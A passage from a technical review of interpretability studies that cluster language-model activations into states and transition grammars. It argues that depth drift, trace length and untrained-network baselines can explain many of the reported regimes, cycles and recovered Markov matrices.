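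This calculation shows what drift could produce. It does not reanalyse LIMEN's data, but those data could test it. If A always filled two thirds of the depth, its self-transition rate would be 0.75 in the 6-layer DistilGPT2, 0.88 in the 12-layer GPT-2 and 0.94 in the 24-layer Qwen model. LIMEN reports a single rate rather than one for each model. Similar rates in all three models would count against this simple version of drift.

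Drift also explains the missing jump because, as with binned noise, a value that changes gradually can't skip the bins in between. Unlike the noise, drift gives the path a direction, so a stationary surrogate would not reproduce the order of the states, and a researcher could mistake a simple trend for a grammar.

A little noise makes a measure near a threshold cross it more than once, which adds A→B and D→A to the possible transitions. Three labels allow nine transitions, and removing the two jumps across the middle, B→D and D→B, leaves seven. LIMEN also counted seven motifs, but it lists only four, so they may not be the same seven.

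Phi-1.5's alternation could have a similar cause if its measure stays close to the threshold between A and B for many layers. According to the forum summary, this model also had an anomalous mix of categories under the threshold rule. Moving the threshold slightly for Phi-1.5 alone would quickly test this.

### Why drift is common

A layer adds its update to what is already there, so the same size of update matters less as the activation grows. Suppose each update is as long as the initial activation and perpendicular to everything before it, which is nearly true of random vectors in a space with many dimensions. The activation then has length $\sqrt{\ell}$ before update $\ell$, and its cosine similarity with the next layer's activation is

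$$\cos\theta_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}}.$$

The similarity rises from 0.71 at the first update to 0.98 at the twenty-fourth. Cutting it at 0.85 and 0.965 puts the first 2 values in the lowest bin, the next 11 in the middle bin and the last 11 in the highest. If these bins are labeled B, A and D, the path is B→A→D, with an A→A rate of 0.909. Matching LIMEN's rate requires choosing the cuts deliberately, but almost any two cuts give the one-way order, even though nothing in this model has been learned.

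Real updates vary in length and aren't all perpendicular. A reply to *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, another LIMEN post, reported a small test of Qwen2.5-0.5B in which middle-layer and final-layer activations had very different lengths. Predictions also drift. In *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, Jung and Jung followed the change in logits from each layer to the next and found consistent patterns with depth across six languages and five tasks.

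Researchers often get a prediction from a middle layer by applying the output matrix trained for the last layer. Middle-layer activations fit that matrix poorly, so the prediction's entropy can also change with depth simply because the fit improves.

*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* found that activation paths stay near a low-dimensional curved surface and that a stochastic equation with few parameters approximates them well. This doesn't rule out regimes, but it shows that a continuous description of the whole path can also work well without regime labels.

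Depth bands can still have different functions. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) report that models change from processing context to forming predictions as depth increases. They combine geometric measurements with interventions on the model, which is better evidence of function than a transition matrix. Even so, this change could be a division of labour among layers. Each layer has its own weights, and a token passes through it once, whereas a single transition matrix applies the same probabilities at every step.

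The two accounts differ in when a token leaves A. Under a fixed division of labour, most tokens would leave at about the same layer. In a Markov chain with a self-transition rate of 0.91, a token that entered A at layer 3 of a 12-layer model would have stayed there through layer 12 with probability 0.43. The distribution of exit layers would therefore distinguish the two accounts better than the average self-transition rate.

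### Depth and confidence baselines

Another forum member replied to the July announcement with a small experiment on public models. The member clustered the models' activations in several ways and compared the clusters with simple variables. Clean transition motifs appeared in the raw activations, but they could align strongly with layer depth. The member gave no figures and presented the experiment as a diagnostic, not as a refutation of LIMEN.

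One of its checks subtracted each layer's average activation before clustering, so that a label described how a token differed from other tokens at the same depth. This weakened the clusters' alignment with depth in some models, but could expose clusters that tracked the type of prompt, the model's confidence or the position in the generated text. Subtraction also removes any real change in function that all tokens undergo at the same layer, so a grammar that disappears may have described real differences in what the layers do.

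The reply also proposed a depth-only baseline, which asks how well the layer number alone predicts the label. For a transition matrix, this baseline has a simple form. If $p_\ell(i)$ is the share of tokens with label $i$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$T^{\text{depth}}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_\ell p_\ell(i)\,p_{\ell+1}(j)}{\sum_\ell p_\ell(i)},$$

where the sums leave out the last layer. Exchanging labels among tokens within each layer produces the same matrix on average. Shuffling the order of the layers is a much weaker control, because it destroys the drift itself, just as shuffling binned noise destroys its autocorrelation. A grammar that exceeds the depth-only matrix shows that individual tokens keep something from layer to layer, though this could still be a continuous difference, such as one token having a higher entropy than another throughout.

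A confidence-only baseline predicts the label from entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. In the Qwen test, these quantities predicted a "stabilization" label very well, and position in the generated text strongly predicted early, middle and late phases. These labels were made for the test and were not LIMEN's own. If LIMEN's labels come from the preprint's logit measures, confidence should predict them well too, because it helped to define them.

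The LIMEN project had already had trouble with confidence. It had divided eight models into two groups by a ratio of two logit measures, which was above 1.5 in one group and below 0.1 in the other. A reply suggested that the ratio might only reflect *temperature*, the overall scale of the logits. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, halving its logits changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits, crossing a fixed threshold of 0.6.

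The author tested this by rescaling each model's logits to match average entropy across the models. GPT-2 and Phi-1.5 changed groups. In later audits, the remaining differences were still strongly associated with temperature, and the author stopped describing the ratio as a direct measure of internal dynamics.

Taking every activation from the same layer rules out depth as the source of the grammar. A reply to *Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama* did this by following the final layer from token to token in 24 generated texts and sorting the readings into five k-means clusters. Consecutive tokens fell in the same cluster at a rate of 0.27 to 0.28, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 after shuffling, and the median visit to a cluster lasted one token. The clusters also reflected confidence and movement more than the activations themselves. Clusters made from confidence and movement alone had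 an agreement score of 0.85 with those made from the full set of measures (1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement), while clusters made from activations alone scored 0.05.

The low rate shows that strong persistence across layers can occur without strong persistence across tokens. It doesn't refute LIMEN's 0.91, because these labels and measures differ from LIMEN's.

The first version of the TinyLlama test also produced a perfect one-way grammar by accident. Movement between tokens has no value at the first token, and curvature has none at the first two. The code filled these gaps with zeros, and k-means put every text's first token in one cluster and every second token in another. Both clusters disappeared when the code excluded those tokens.

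### What would go beyond depth bands

LIMEN's author accepted the criticism of the July grammar, agreed that the result would be trivial if B→A→D merely followed layer order, and planned another round of controls, V24.2. LIMEN's next public release, *Prototype of LIMEN Runtime Audit*, doesn't report those controls. It drops the grammar and measures continuous quantities such as path length, turning angle and entropy. It states that these measurements don't establish universal attractors, the meaning of a state or the quality of an answer.

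A reply to that release found a different shared trend. It used the new measures to estimate how far a model was from the end of its training, by comparing it with the finished model. Across six training runs, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true distance, and 0.92 when the finished model came from a different run. The measures therefore seem to reflect a stage of training, or a scale of activation, common to all the runs.

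To show that the regimes are real, LIMEN would first have to publish the thresholds and apply them unchanged to new prompts and models. Tokens at the same layer would then need to have different labels, and those labels would need to predict what happens next better than depth, confidence and the unbinned measure do. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of each model would show how much of the path comes from adding updates to a growing activation.

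Plateaus would be another sign of distinct regimes. *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* uses runs of layers over which a signal stays flat as a proxy for metastability. A steady drift has no such runs, but the similarity in the random-update model also flattens, changing by less than 0.01 per layer from the sixth update on. A convincing plateau would therefore have to end in a rapid change, at a layer that varies between tokens.

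Interventions could test whether the model uses the regimes. A researcher could take two tokens at the same layer, one labelled A and the other B, and replace the first token's activation with the second's after matching the activations' lengths. If the model uses the regimes, the altered token should follow the path typical of B, and its prediction should change accordingly. Swapping activations between layers would confound the test by changing the depth as well as the regime.

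In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues study correct and incorrect inferences by following the path of activations across layers, because probes of a single layer can learn surface features of the wording. To serve as the proposed error signal, a B→D jump would have to predict errors on new questions better than either that continuous path or entropy alone. Otherwise the jump might only mark places where the measure changed quickly, which would happen more often in a model with few layers.

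## Reasoning steps clustered into graphs and Markov chains

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a difficult question. Several groups have clustered the activations of these steps and studied the order in which the clusters occur. Because every activation comes from the same layer, differences between layers can't produce an apparent grammar in that order, but the length of the text and the position of each step still can.

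### Graphs of visited clusters

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, studied reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering. They treated each line of output as one step and averaged the activations of its tokens, usually at a layer 90% of the way through the model. They pooled these averages across all the questions in a dataset and used k-means to divide them into 200 clusters. They then built a graph for each question, with the clusters the model visited as nodes and an arrow from each step's cluster to the next step's.

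Some clusters had recognizable content. On grade-school maths problems, one contained lines of multiplication, another lines of addition, and a third lines with the word "wait", where the model rechecks its work.

A graph has a *cycle* if the model returns to a cluster after leaving it, and the cycle count is the number of returns to the most visited cluster. The *diameter* is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes, where the length of an arrow is the distance between the two cluster centres. The *small-world index* is

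$$S = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how often two neighbours of a node are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average path length. The other two quantities are approximate values for a random graph with the same number of nodes and links.

Minegishi and colleagues compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the base models they were trained from. The largest reasoning model's graphs averaged about five cycles per question. They also had larger diameters than its base model's graphs and a small-world index about six times as high. Cycles became more common as the datasets got harder, from GSM8K (grade-school problems) to MATH500 (competition problems) to the 2024 AIME (a difficult mathematics contest).

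Minegishi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on two versions of a set of 1,000 worked examples. The better version raised accuracy on the AIME from 50.0% to 56.7% and produced larger diameters. They suggest that wider exploration and repeated visits help the models reason.

They repeated the cycle comparison with 50 and 100 clusters and at several layers, and the reasoning model always had more cycles. But they didn't compare traces of equal length, or compare the graphs with graphs built from random visits to the clusters.

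### How many cycles chance produces

Suppose each step lands in one of $K$ clusters at random, whatever came before. The probability that a trace of $n$ steps visits some cluster more than once is

$$P(\text{revisit}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{K}\right).$$

This is the birthday problem, with clusters in place of birthdays.

| Steps in the trace | 200 clusters | 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|
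| 10 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| 50 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Ignoring immediate repeats, as Minegishi and colleagues do, lowers the probability of a cycle to about 0.17 for 10 steps and 200 clusters, and hardly changes it for 50 steps. The graph for 50 lines of output will therefore almost always contain a cycle, while the graph for 10 lines usually won't, even if the model doesn't reconsider anything in either case.

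Reasoning models write long traces. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) split the output of four smaller reasoning models at blank lines and found that half of the failed attempts had at least 100 steps. Harder questions probably also lead to longer answers, which could explain why cycles became more common from GSM8K to the AIME. Repeating the analysis with different layers or numbers of clusters can't rule this out, because the traces stay the same length.

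Five returns to one cluster are less likely to happen by chance. If visits were spread evenly over all 200 clusters, they would become likely only in traces of about 300 steps or more. But a solution to one problem probably uses only some of the clusters. If it uses only 20, about half of random 50-step traces return to some cluster at least five times.

The cycle count is also a poor measure of order. It depends on how often the most common label appears, apart from immediate repeats, so shuffling the steps would leave it nearly unchanged or raise it. For example, AAABC has no cycle, but the same labels in the order ABACA have two returns to A. A better control would cut the traces of both models to the same number of steps before counting.

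Trace length also affects the other two measures. A trace that never revisits a cluster is a simple chain, and every new step adds to its diameter. A chain contains no triangles, so $C$ and the small-world index are both zero. A base model that writes short, acyclic solutions must therefore have a low small-world index, so this result partly restates the result about cycles.

The small-world index also depends on the scale of the activations, because Minegishi and colleagues measure $L$ in distances between cluster centres but $L_{\text{rand}}$ in numbers of links. Doubling the length of every activation vector would halve the index and double the diameter without changing which clusters the model visits. They interpreted larger diameters in deeper layers as broader exploration, but activation vectors often get longer with depth, which would also increase the diameter.

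### What the clusters group together

K-means divides the activation space into 200 neighbouring cells even if the points form a continuous cloud with no gaps. Consecutive steps near a boundary may alternate between two labels because of slight differences in wording, so the graph shows repeated cycles although the activation has hardly moved. Comparing each step's distances to its nearest and second-nearest cluster centres would show how often this happens. Mishra and colleagues made a similar comparison with EEG maps.

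Even well-separated clusters may not correspond to stages of reasoning. A solution that adds, multiplies and adds again returns to the addition cluster, but the model hasn't gone back to an earlier idea. Clusters may also reflect a problem's topic or a line's formatting, and language seems to matter too. Every AIME graph from the 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle, a higher share than for the larger and more accurate 32-billion-parameter model. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's switching back and forth between languages.

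Chang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by defining the labels from the text. They had a language model sort steps into four roles: setup, analysis, verification and final answer. Compared with correct solutions, incorrect ones moved from analysis to verification about 4 percentage points more often, and from verification back to analysis about 6 points less often. These differences are easier to interpret than a cycle between unnamed clusters, though they still depend on how the labelling model separates the roles.

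These labels are not a first-order Markov chain either. An analysis step follows another with probability 0.715, but after two analysis steps in a row, the probability of a third is 0.762. When Chang and colleagues compared chains of different orders, a second-order chain had the lowest BIC. As with EEG microstates, this added dependence on earlier steps doesn't imply a richer grammar.

### A Markov chain whose states follow the step number

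In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted a first-order Markov chain to clustered reasoning steps. The steps came from Gemma 2B, Llama 3B and Qwen 7B answering questions about mathematics, common sense and facts. The prompts asked for step-by-step solutions, which the researchers split at markers such as "Step 1:".

They first reduce each token's final-layer activation to 128 numbers. If the rows of $X_t$ are the reduced activations of the tokens in step $t$, they compute

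$$G_t = G_{t-1} + X_t^{\top}X_t$$

and represent the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of $G_t$. They then sort these lists of eigenvalues into five k-means clusters and count the transitions between them.

This representation gives the states a built-in direction because adding $X_t^{\top}X_t$ never lowers an eigenvalue, so all 64 numbers rise or stay the same at every step. The eigenvalues of $G_t$ sum to the total squared length of all the token activations so far. If tokens have similar activation lengths, this sum is roughly proportional to the number of tokens the model has written.

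If every step in a set of ten-step traces adds the same amount, k-means with five clusters puts steps 1 and 2 in one cluster, steps 3 and 4 in the next, and so on. Each of the first four labels repeats half the time and otherwise leads to the next label, while the fifth always repeats. The clusters explain 97% of the variance. The transition matrix alone would suggest a reasoning process that moves through four phases and settles in a fifth, even though the growth is steady and has no stages.

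The published clusters fit this pattern. For Llama on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, the five clusters have average step numbers of 1.16, 1.58, 2.14, 3.09 and 6.47. The highest of these averages is between 6.35 and 6.56 in all nine combinations of model and dataset that Yu and colleagues tabulate, whether the questions are about arithmetic or social situations.

Yu and colleagues treat the ordering as evidence that the clusters have meaningful roles. They named each Llama cluster after reading its steps, but the names don't follow the expected order. "Answer synthesis" comes third, before "scenario description" and "detailed option evaluation". Some names also don't match the descriptions beside them in the table, so they may be in the wrong rows.

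They also simulated ten-step sequences from the fitted chain and compared the average position of each cluster with its real position. The ranking of clusters by position matched perfectly in seven of the nine cases. A chain fitted to steady growth would pass this test too, because it also moves from early labels to late ones. Five clusters have only 120 possible rankings, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is about 0.008, not the 0.001 in their table. The positions themselves matched less well. In the simulations, the latest cluster's average position was between steps 3.0 and 4.7, well before its real position near 6.5.

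The depth-only baseline for layers would work here with step number in place of depth. An even simpler check would be to represent each step by its own $X_t^{\top}X_t$, without the running total. If the clusters still appeared in the same order, accumulation couldn't be the cause.

*CTRLS* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses related states to guide a model's reasoning. The paper assumes the Markov property on the grounds that each state encodes all the text so far. That assumption might be reasonable for a detailed continuous representation, but not necessarily for a few cluster weights.

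### Predicting wrong answers from the states

*How Hard Does It Think?* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Yu and colleagues' states, using the same running total and seven clusters. It adds a continuous measure called reasoning energy. This is the amount that the pattern of similarities among a step's tokens changes from each layer to the next, summed over the layers. Wei, Wu and colleagues compute it for three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on six datasets, usually with 800 questions each.

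Energy differed between clusters, but not consistently. The final cluster often had the highest energy in Gemma and Llama but the lowest in Phi. Since the clusters probably follow the amount of text written so far, these differences may reflect a step's position in the trace rather than its role. Incorrect solutions tended to have lower energy in some clusters, particularly late ones.

To predict wrong answers, Wei and colleagues used seven statistics of the energy and five of the state sequence, such as the number of revisits and distinct transitions. They added the total number of tokens because length and energy each provide information that the other doesn't. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

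The combined predictor beat token count alone in 12 of 18 comparisons, tied in three and lost in three. Only two of the wins were by more than 0.02, both for Gemma on mathematics. For Llama on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, token count scored 0.58 and the combined predictor scored 0.49.

F1 can also be high when a predictor has learned very little. Phi answered 5% of the questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, so flagging every answer as wrong would give an F1 of 0.974, the same as the combined predictor's. On GSM8K, flagging every answer would give about 0.52 for Llama and 0.28 for Gemma, while the combined predictor scored 0.53 and 0.29. These results are weak evidence that the predictor is useful. They also don't show how much the states contribute, because the predictor combines them with energy and length.

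### Graphs that change with the method

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn to Reason*, argue that graphs extracted from activations have a *node stability problem*. The nodes change with the layer, how the text is divided, the clustering algorithm and the training checkpoint. Many different sentences can express the same concept, and the relation between sentences and concepts shifts during training. A node at one checkpoint may therefore have no counterpart at the next.

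The studies above divide the text into steps differently. Minegishi and colleagues cut at every new line, Chang and colleagues at blank lines, and Yu and colleagues at numbered step markers. Hu and colleagues describe cutting where the next token is especially uncertain. A long calculation on one line can therefore be a single step in one graph and several in another.

Node instability affects some claims more than others. Minegishi and colleagues' comparison between reasoning and base models held across several layers and cluster counts, so it doesn't depend on one particular graph. Claims about which cluster follows which, or about how a graph grows during training, depend on the nodes staying the same.

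In their revised version, Hu and colleagues propose *predictive state variables* as an alternative. These resemble causal states, except that the distributions over what comes next only have to agree to a fixed precision. The definition doesn't depend on the layer or a clustering algorithm. They tested the definition on a 14,000-parameter transformer that had learned to solve a sliding puzzle, and reported compression of 78% to 93%, depending on how coarsely they rounded the probabilities.

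This answers Kolen's objection to clustering by position, but it still requires a partition. Rounding probabilities divides a continuous range into bins, and the number of states depends on the bin width. Hu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity must merge many histories, because the number of distributions it can distinguish grows at most exponentially with the dimension of its activations. For a model with thousands of dimensions, this limit is far higher than the number of histories anyone could test. Text also has many more possible continuations than a small puzzle, so it is much harder to check whether two histories have the same future.

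### Detecting hallucinations with clustered activations

Labels can be useful even if they don't correspond to states in the model. *PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses labels to detect hallucinations (plausible but false statements). It reduces the activation of each generated token to a few dimensions, then labels it by either dividing the space into a grid or fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

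They then fit one Markov model to the label sequences of truthful answers and another to those of hallucinated answers. They classify a new answer as a hallucination if its labels are more probable under the second model, after allowing for how common hallucinations are. In another version, they fit a hidden Markov model to the labels and learn which latent states are more common in hallucinated answers. Both versions need fewer than 100 labelled examples.

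The table gives the range of AUC scores across four models with 13 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| three detectors using continuous activations | 0.59–0.67 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Markov model of labels | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 |
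| HMM of labels | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |

The HMM clearly did best, and Zhu and colleagues credit the transitions between states. But their formula for scoring a new answer leaves the transitions out. It assumes that each latent state depends only on whether the answer is a hallucination, not on the state before it. If $y$ is the type of answer, $o_t$ the label of token $t$ and $s$ a latent state, the formula simplifies to

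$$P(y \mid o_1,\dots,o_n) \propto P(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_s P(s\mid y)\,P(o_t\mid s).$$

Reordering the labels doesn't change this product. Transitions affect the score only indirectly, because Zhu and colleagues use them to fit the latent states. The plain Markov model, which does use label order to score an answer, did worse. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that the labels are useful than that a transition grammar is.

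They also don't show that discrete labels are better than continuous activations. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier detectors typically use the activation of a single token, while theirs uses the whole answer. The improvement could come from the additional tokens.

More recent detectors that use continuous activations have scored higher on the same benchmarks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUC scores of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA and at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering set. These scores come from each detector's best layer, so they may be slightly optimistic. Zhu and colleagues also tested different models, so the scores can't be used to rank the two methods. They still show that a detector can perform very well without dividing activations into states.

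The HaluEval score may partly reflect superficial differences between true and false answers. A simple measure of how widely the model spreads its attention in its first block, before most of its processing, reaches 0.866 to 0.941. Differences in answer length or wording could produce this result, and clustered labels could pick up the same cues.

A fairer comparison would train a continuous classifier on the average activation over the whole answer, using the same small set of labelled examples. If the clustered labels still did better, that might be because the frequencies of a few labels are easier to estimate from 100 examples than separate weights for thousands of activation dimensions.

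## Transformers trained on sequences with known states

Nobody knows the true states behind a chain of thought, if there are any, so clusters of activations can't be checked against them. Several researchers have therefore trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models (HMMs), where the latent states and the transition matrix are known.

### Recovering a known transition matrix

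In Markovian Circuit Tracing, Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a four-state HMM. X sorted the activations into four k-means clusters, counted the transitions between clusters and compared the resulting matrix with the true one. The clusters were unlabeled, so X paired each one with the latent state it matched best, which requires knowing the true states.

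The error measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Each row of a transition matrix is a distribution over next states, so the error is an average over the four rows:

$$\text{error} = \frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} T_{ij}\,\ln\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat T_{ij}}$$

Here $T$ is the true matrix and $\hat T$ the recovered one. If a true row is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a recovered row of (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) has an error of 0.10, and one with four equal entries has an error of 0.45.

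X tested three conditions, which differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. In the easy condition, three of the states each emit a typical symbol 72% to 78% of the time, and the fourth usually emits one of two other symbols. In the hard condition, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

With easily identified states, the error was 0.114 for trained networks, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. An untrained network had nearly the same error, 0.120, so the low error is not good evidence that training produced the states. In the medium condition, the error was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones, so training may have helped a little. In the hard condition, recovery was no better than random.

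### Why an untrained network does so well

An untrained transformer still gives each symbol its own fixed vector, and its layers carry that vector forward. Its activations can therefore cluster by the current symbol, much as activations in Kolen's untrained recurrent networks cluster by recent input. When the symbol almost determines the state, the transitions between these clusters resemble the state transitions of the source.

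The table can be produced without a trained network, by using X's symbol probabilities for the easy condition to label each symbol with the state that emits it most often. If the source stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each other state with probability 0.1, the transition matrix of these labels has an error of 0.12. These two transition probabilities are invented, and the exact error depends on them.

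X's broader benchmark, with six families of HMM and three runs of each, supports this explanation. Most of what the clusters recovered was already in the input. In the persistent family, clustering the symbol embeddings before any layer had processed them gave an error of 0.473, compared with 0.388 after the second layer. In the six-state family, the error was 0.677 before any layer and 0.673 after the second.

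Other methods have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret. Standard interpretability scores were often similar for trained and randomized models. The scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so a consistent vector for each token seems to be enough for a good score. However, only the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

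*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing findings from a trained network with those from the same architecture with random weights. If the trained network's transition matrix matches the untrained one, it isn't evidence that the network learned the states, though the network may still use them.

### What the labels remember

X also measured how much past labels help predict the next one in held-out sequences. The table gives the average reduction in uncertainty for the six families, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

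| HMM family | Gain from current label | Further gain from previous label | Error of recovered matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| persistent states | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.388 |
| easily identified states | 0.056 | 0.016 | 0.265 |
| three states | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.107 |
| six states | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.673 |
| ambiguous symbols | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.441 |
| nearly uniform transitions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.027 |

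In the persistent family, the current true state would give a gain of about 0.67, and adding the previous state would give no further gain. The labels are much less informative than the states, and their dependence on the past extends further back.

The last row shows that the error can be low even when the clusters don't recover the latent states. The source with nearly uniform transitions gave the lowest error, although the clusters matched the latent states only 26% of the time, where guessing would score about 25%. Labels that carry no information also produce nearly uniform transition probabilities, so they fit this source almost perfectly.

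### Swapping and forcing

To test whether the network uses the differences between clusters, X replaced one activation with another from the same cluster or a different one and measured the KL divergence in the predictions. In the easy condition, the divergence was 0.0087 for swaps within a cluster and 0.236 for swaps between clusters, a ratio of 27. The ratio was 11 in the medium condition and 3 in the hard one.

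A continuous activation would also produce a large ratio, because points in the same cluster are closer together than points in different clusters. Suppose activations are spread evenly along a line, the line is cut into four equal bins, and the effect of a swap grows with the square of the distance, as KL divergence does for small changes. Swaps between bins would then have, on average, 21 times the effect of swaps within a bin, even though the line has no states. A stricter test would compare swaps that cross a boundary with swaps over the same distance that don't.

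In the forcing experiment, part of the six-family benchmark, X replaced an activation with the mean of a cluster. If the source were known to be in state $i$, the correct prediction for the next symbol $v$ would be

$$P(v) = \sum_j T_{ij}\,E_{jv},$$

where $E_{jv}$ is the probability that state $j$ emits $v$. The table gives the average KL divergence from this target.

| Replacement activation | KL from target |
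|---|---|
| none | 0.196 |
| mean of the matching cluster | 0.053 |
| mean of activations from the true state | 0.074 |
| average of all the cluster means | 0.147 |
| mean of a cluster with shuffled labels | 0.157 |
| random activation | 0.167 |
| mean of a wrong cluster | 0.206 |

This is better evidence than the recovered matrix, since an untrained network wouldn't be expected to make the correct prediction. The matching cluster's mean did better than the mean of activations from the true state, probably because the second mean includes activations from moments when the symbols seen so far made a different state more likely.

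Still, moving to another part of a continuous space could change the prediction in the same way. Torre and colleagues' networks also responded to interventions as expected, even though they didn't have a separate stable point for each latent state. X forced states in one layer, at one position, and checked only the next symbol, so the experiment didn't test whether the network then follows the predicted path. The clusters came from the same sequences used to evaluate them, and the models in this benchmark had only about 275,000 parameters.

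### Probabilities instead of states

A network that sees only symbols usually can't know which latent state the source is in. The best it can do is keep track of how probable each state is. This set of probabilities is called a *belief state*. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after symbol $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

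where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, suppose a three-state source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If an observer starts at an unknown point and sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. If another 1 follows, the first was the fixed one and the second was random, so from then on the observer knows the state exactly and three labels are enough.

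With other sources, the observer never becomes certain of the latent state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on one such source, which has three latent states. The observer's belief states, each a set of probabilities for the three latent states, are points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and together these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the three probabilities and found the same fractal in the activations.

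The detailed fractal emerged gradually during training, unlike X's easy transition matrix, which was there from the start. A map fitted to 20% of the data still produced the fractal on the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled across inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

Shai and colleagues' second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has five latent states but 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). They found the belief states only when they combined the activations of all layers, so clustering a single layer could have missed them.

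*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks represent this geometry too. But a linear representation isn't logically necessary, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task without one.

### Why four labels aren't enough for four states

With four latent states, a belief is a point in a tetrahedron. Cutting the tetrahedron into four regions, one around each corner, records roughly which state is most probable but discards how probable it is. Suppose the source again stays in its state with probability 0.7. If the first state currently has probability 0.97, the source will be in that state at the next step with probability 0.68. If the first state has probability 0.55, that chance is 0.43. Both beliefs would get the same label, and a transition matrix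 would average over them.

The previous label then helps, as with the median split, because it shows whether the belief has only just crossed into the region.

In X's benchmark, clustering the exact belief states into as many clusters as there were latent states gave an error of 0.050 in the persistent family but 0.208 in the six-state family. With ambiguous symbols, the error averaged 0.565 and varied greatly between runs. A few clusters may therefore not recover the transition matrix, even when the belief states are known exactly.

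Adding clusters doesn't usually reach a natural stopping point either. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, explain that an HMM with finitely many states generically requires infinitely many belief states for optimal prediction. An approximation can still be useful. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, divide the space of beliefs into small boxes and show that the lost predictability shrinks at least in proportion to the width of a box. If $D$ is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs, the number of boxes needed to limit the loss to $d$ grows no faster than

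$$\left(\frac1d\right)^{D}.$$

In one of their three-state examples, $D$ is about 1.9, so halving the loss takes up to 3.7 times as many boxes. Dividing the space into boxes is here a deliberate compression with a known loss, as in the economists' approximations.

### Belief states in large language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on the HMMs used in the tests. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 HMMs and fitted linear maps to activations from the last 5,000. At the best layer, these maps predicted the belief states at held-out positions with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

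Some of that success comes from easily available information. Activations from simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before it, also predicted the corresponding beliefs surprisingly well for three of the four types of HMM. Activations from the real sequences usually did better once the beliefs depended on enough past letters.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activation that represented the belief. When they did this at the last ten positions, particularly in the final third of the layers, the prediction moved towards the one implied by the new belief. Inserting an unrelated random belief didn't have this effect. However, the next letter's probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the change in the prediction could come from only the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. It is unclear whether the model uses the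 rest of the belief for later predictions.

### When the state is always certain

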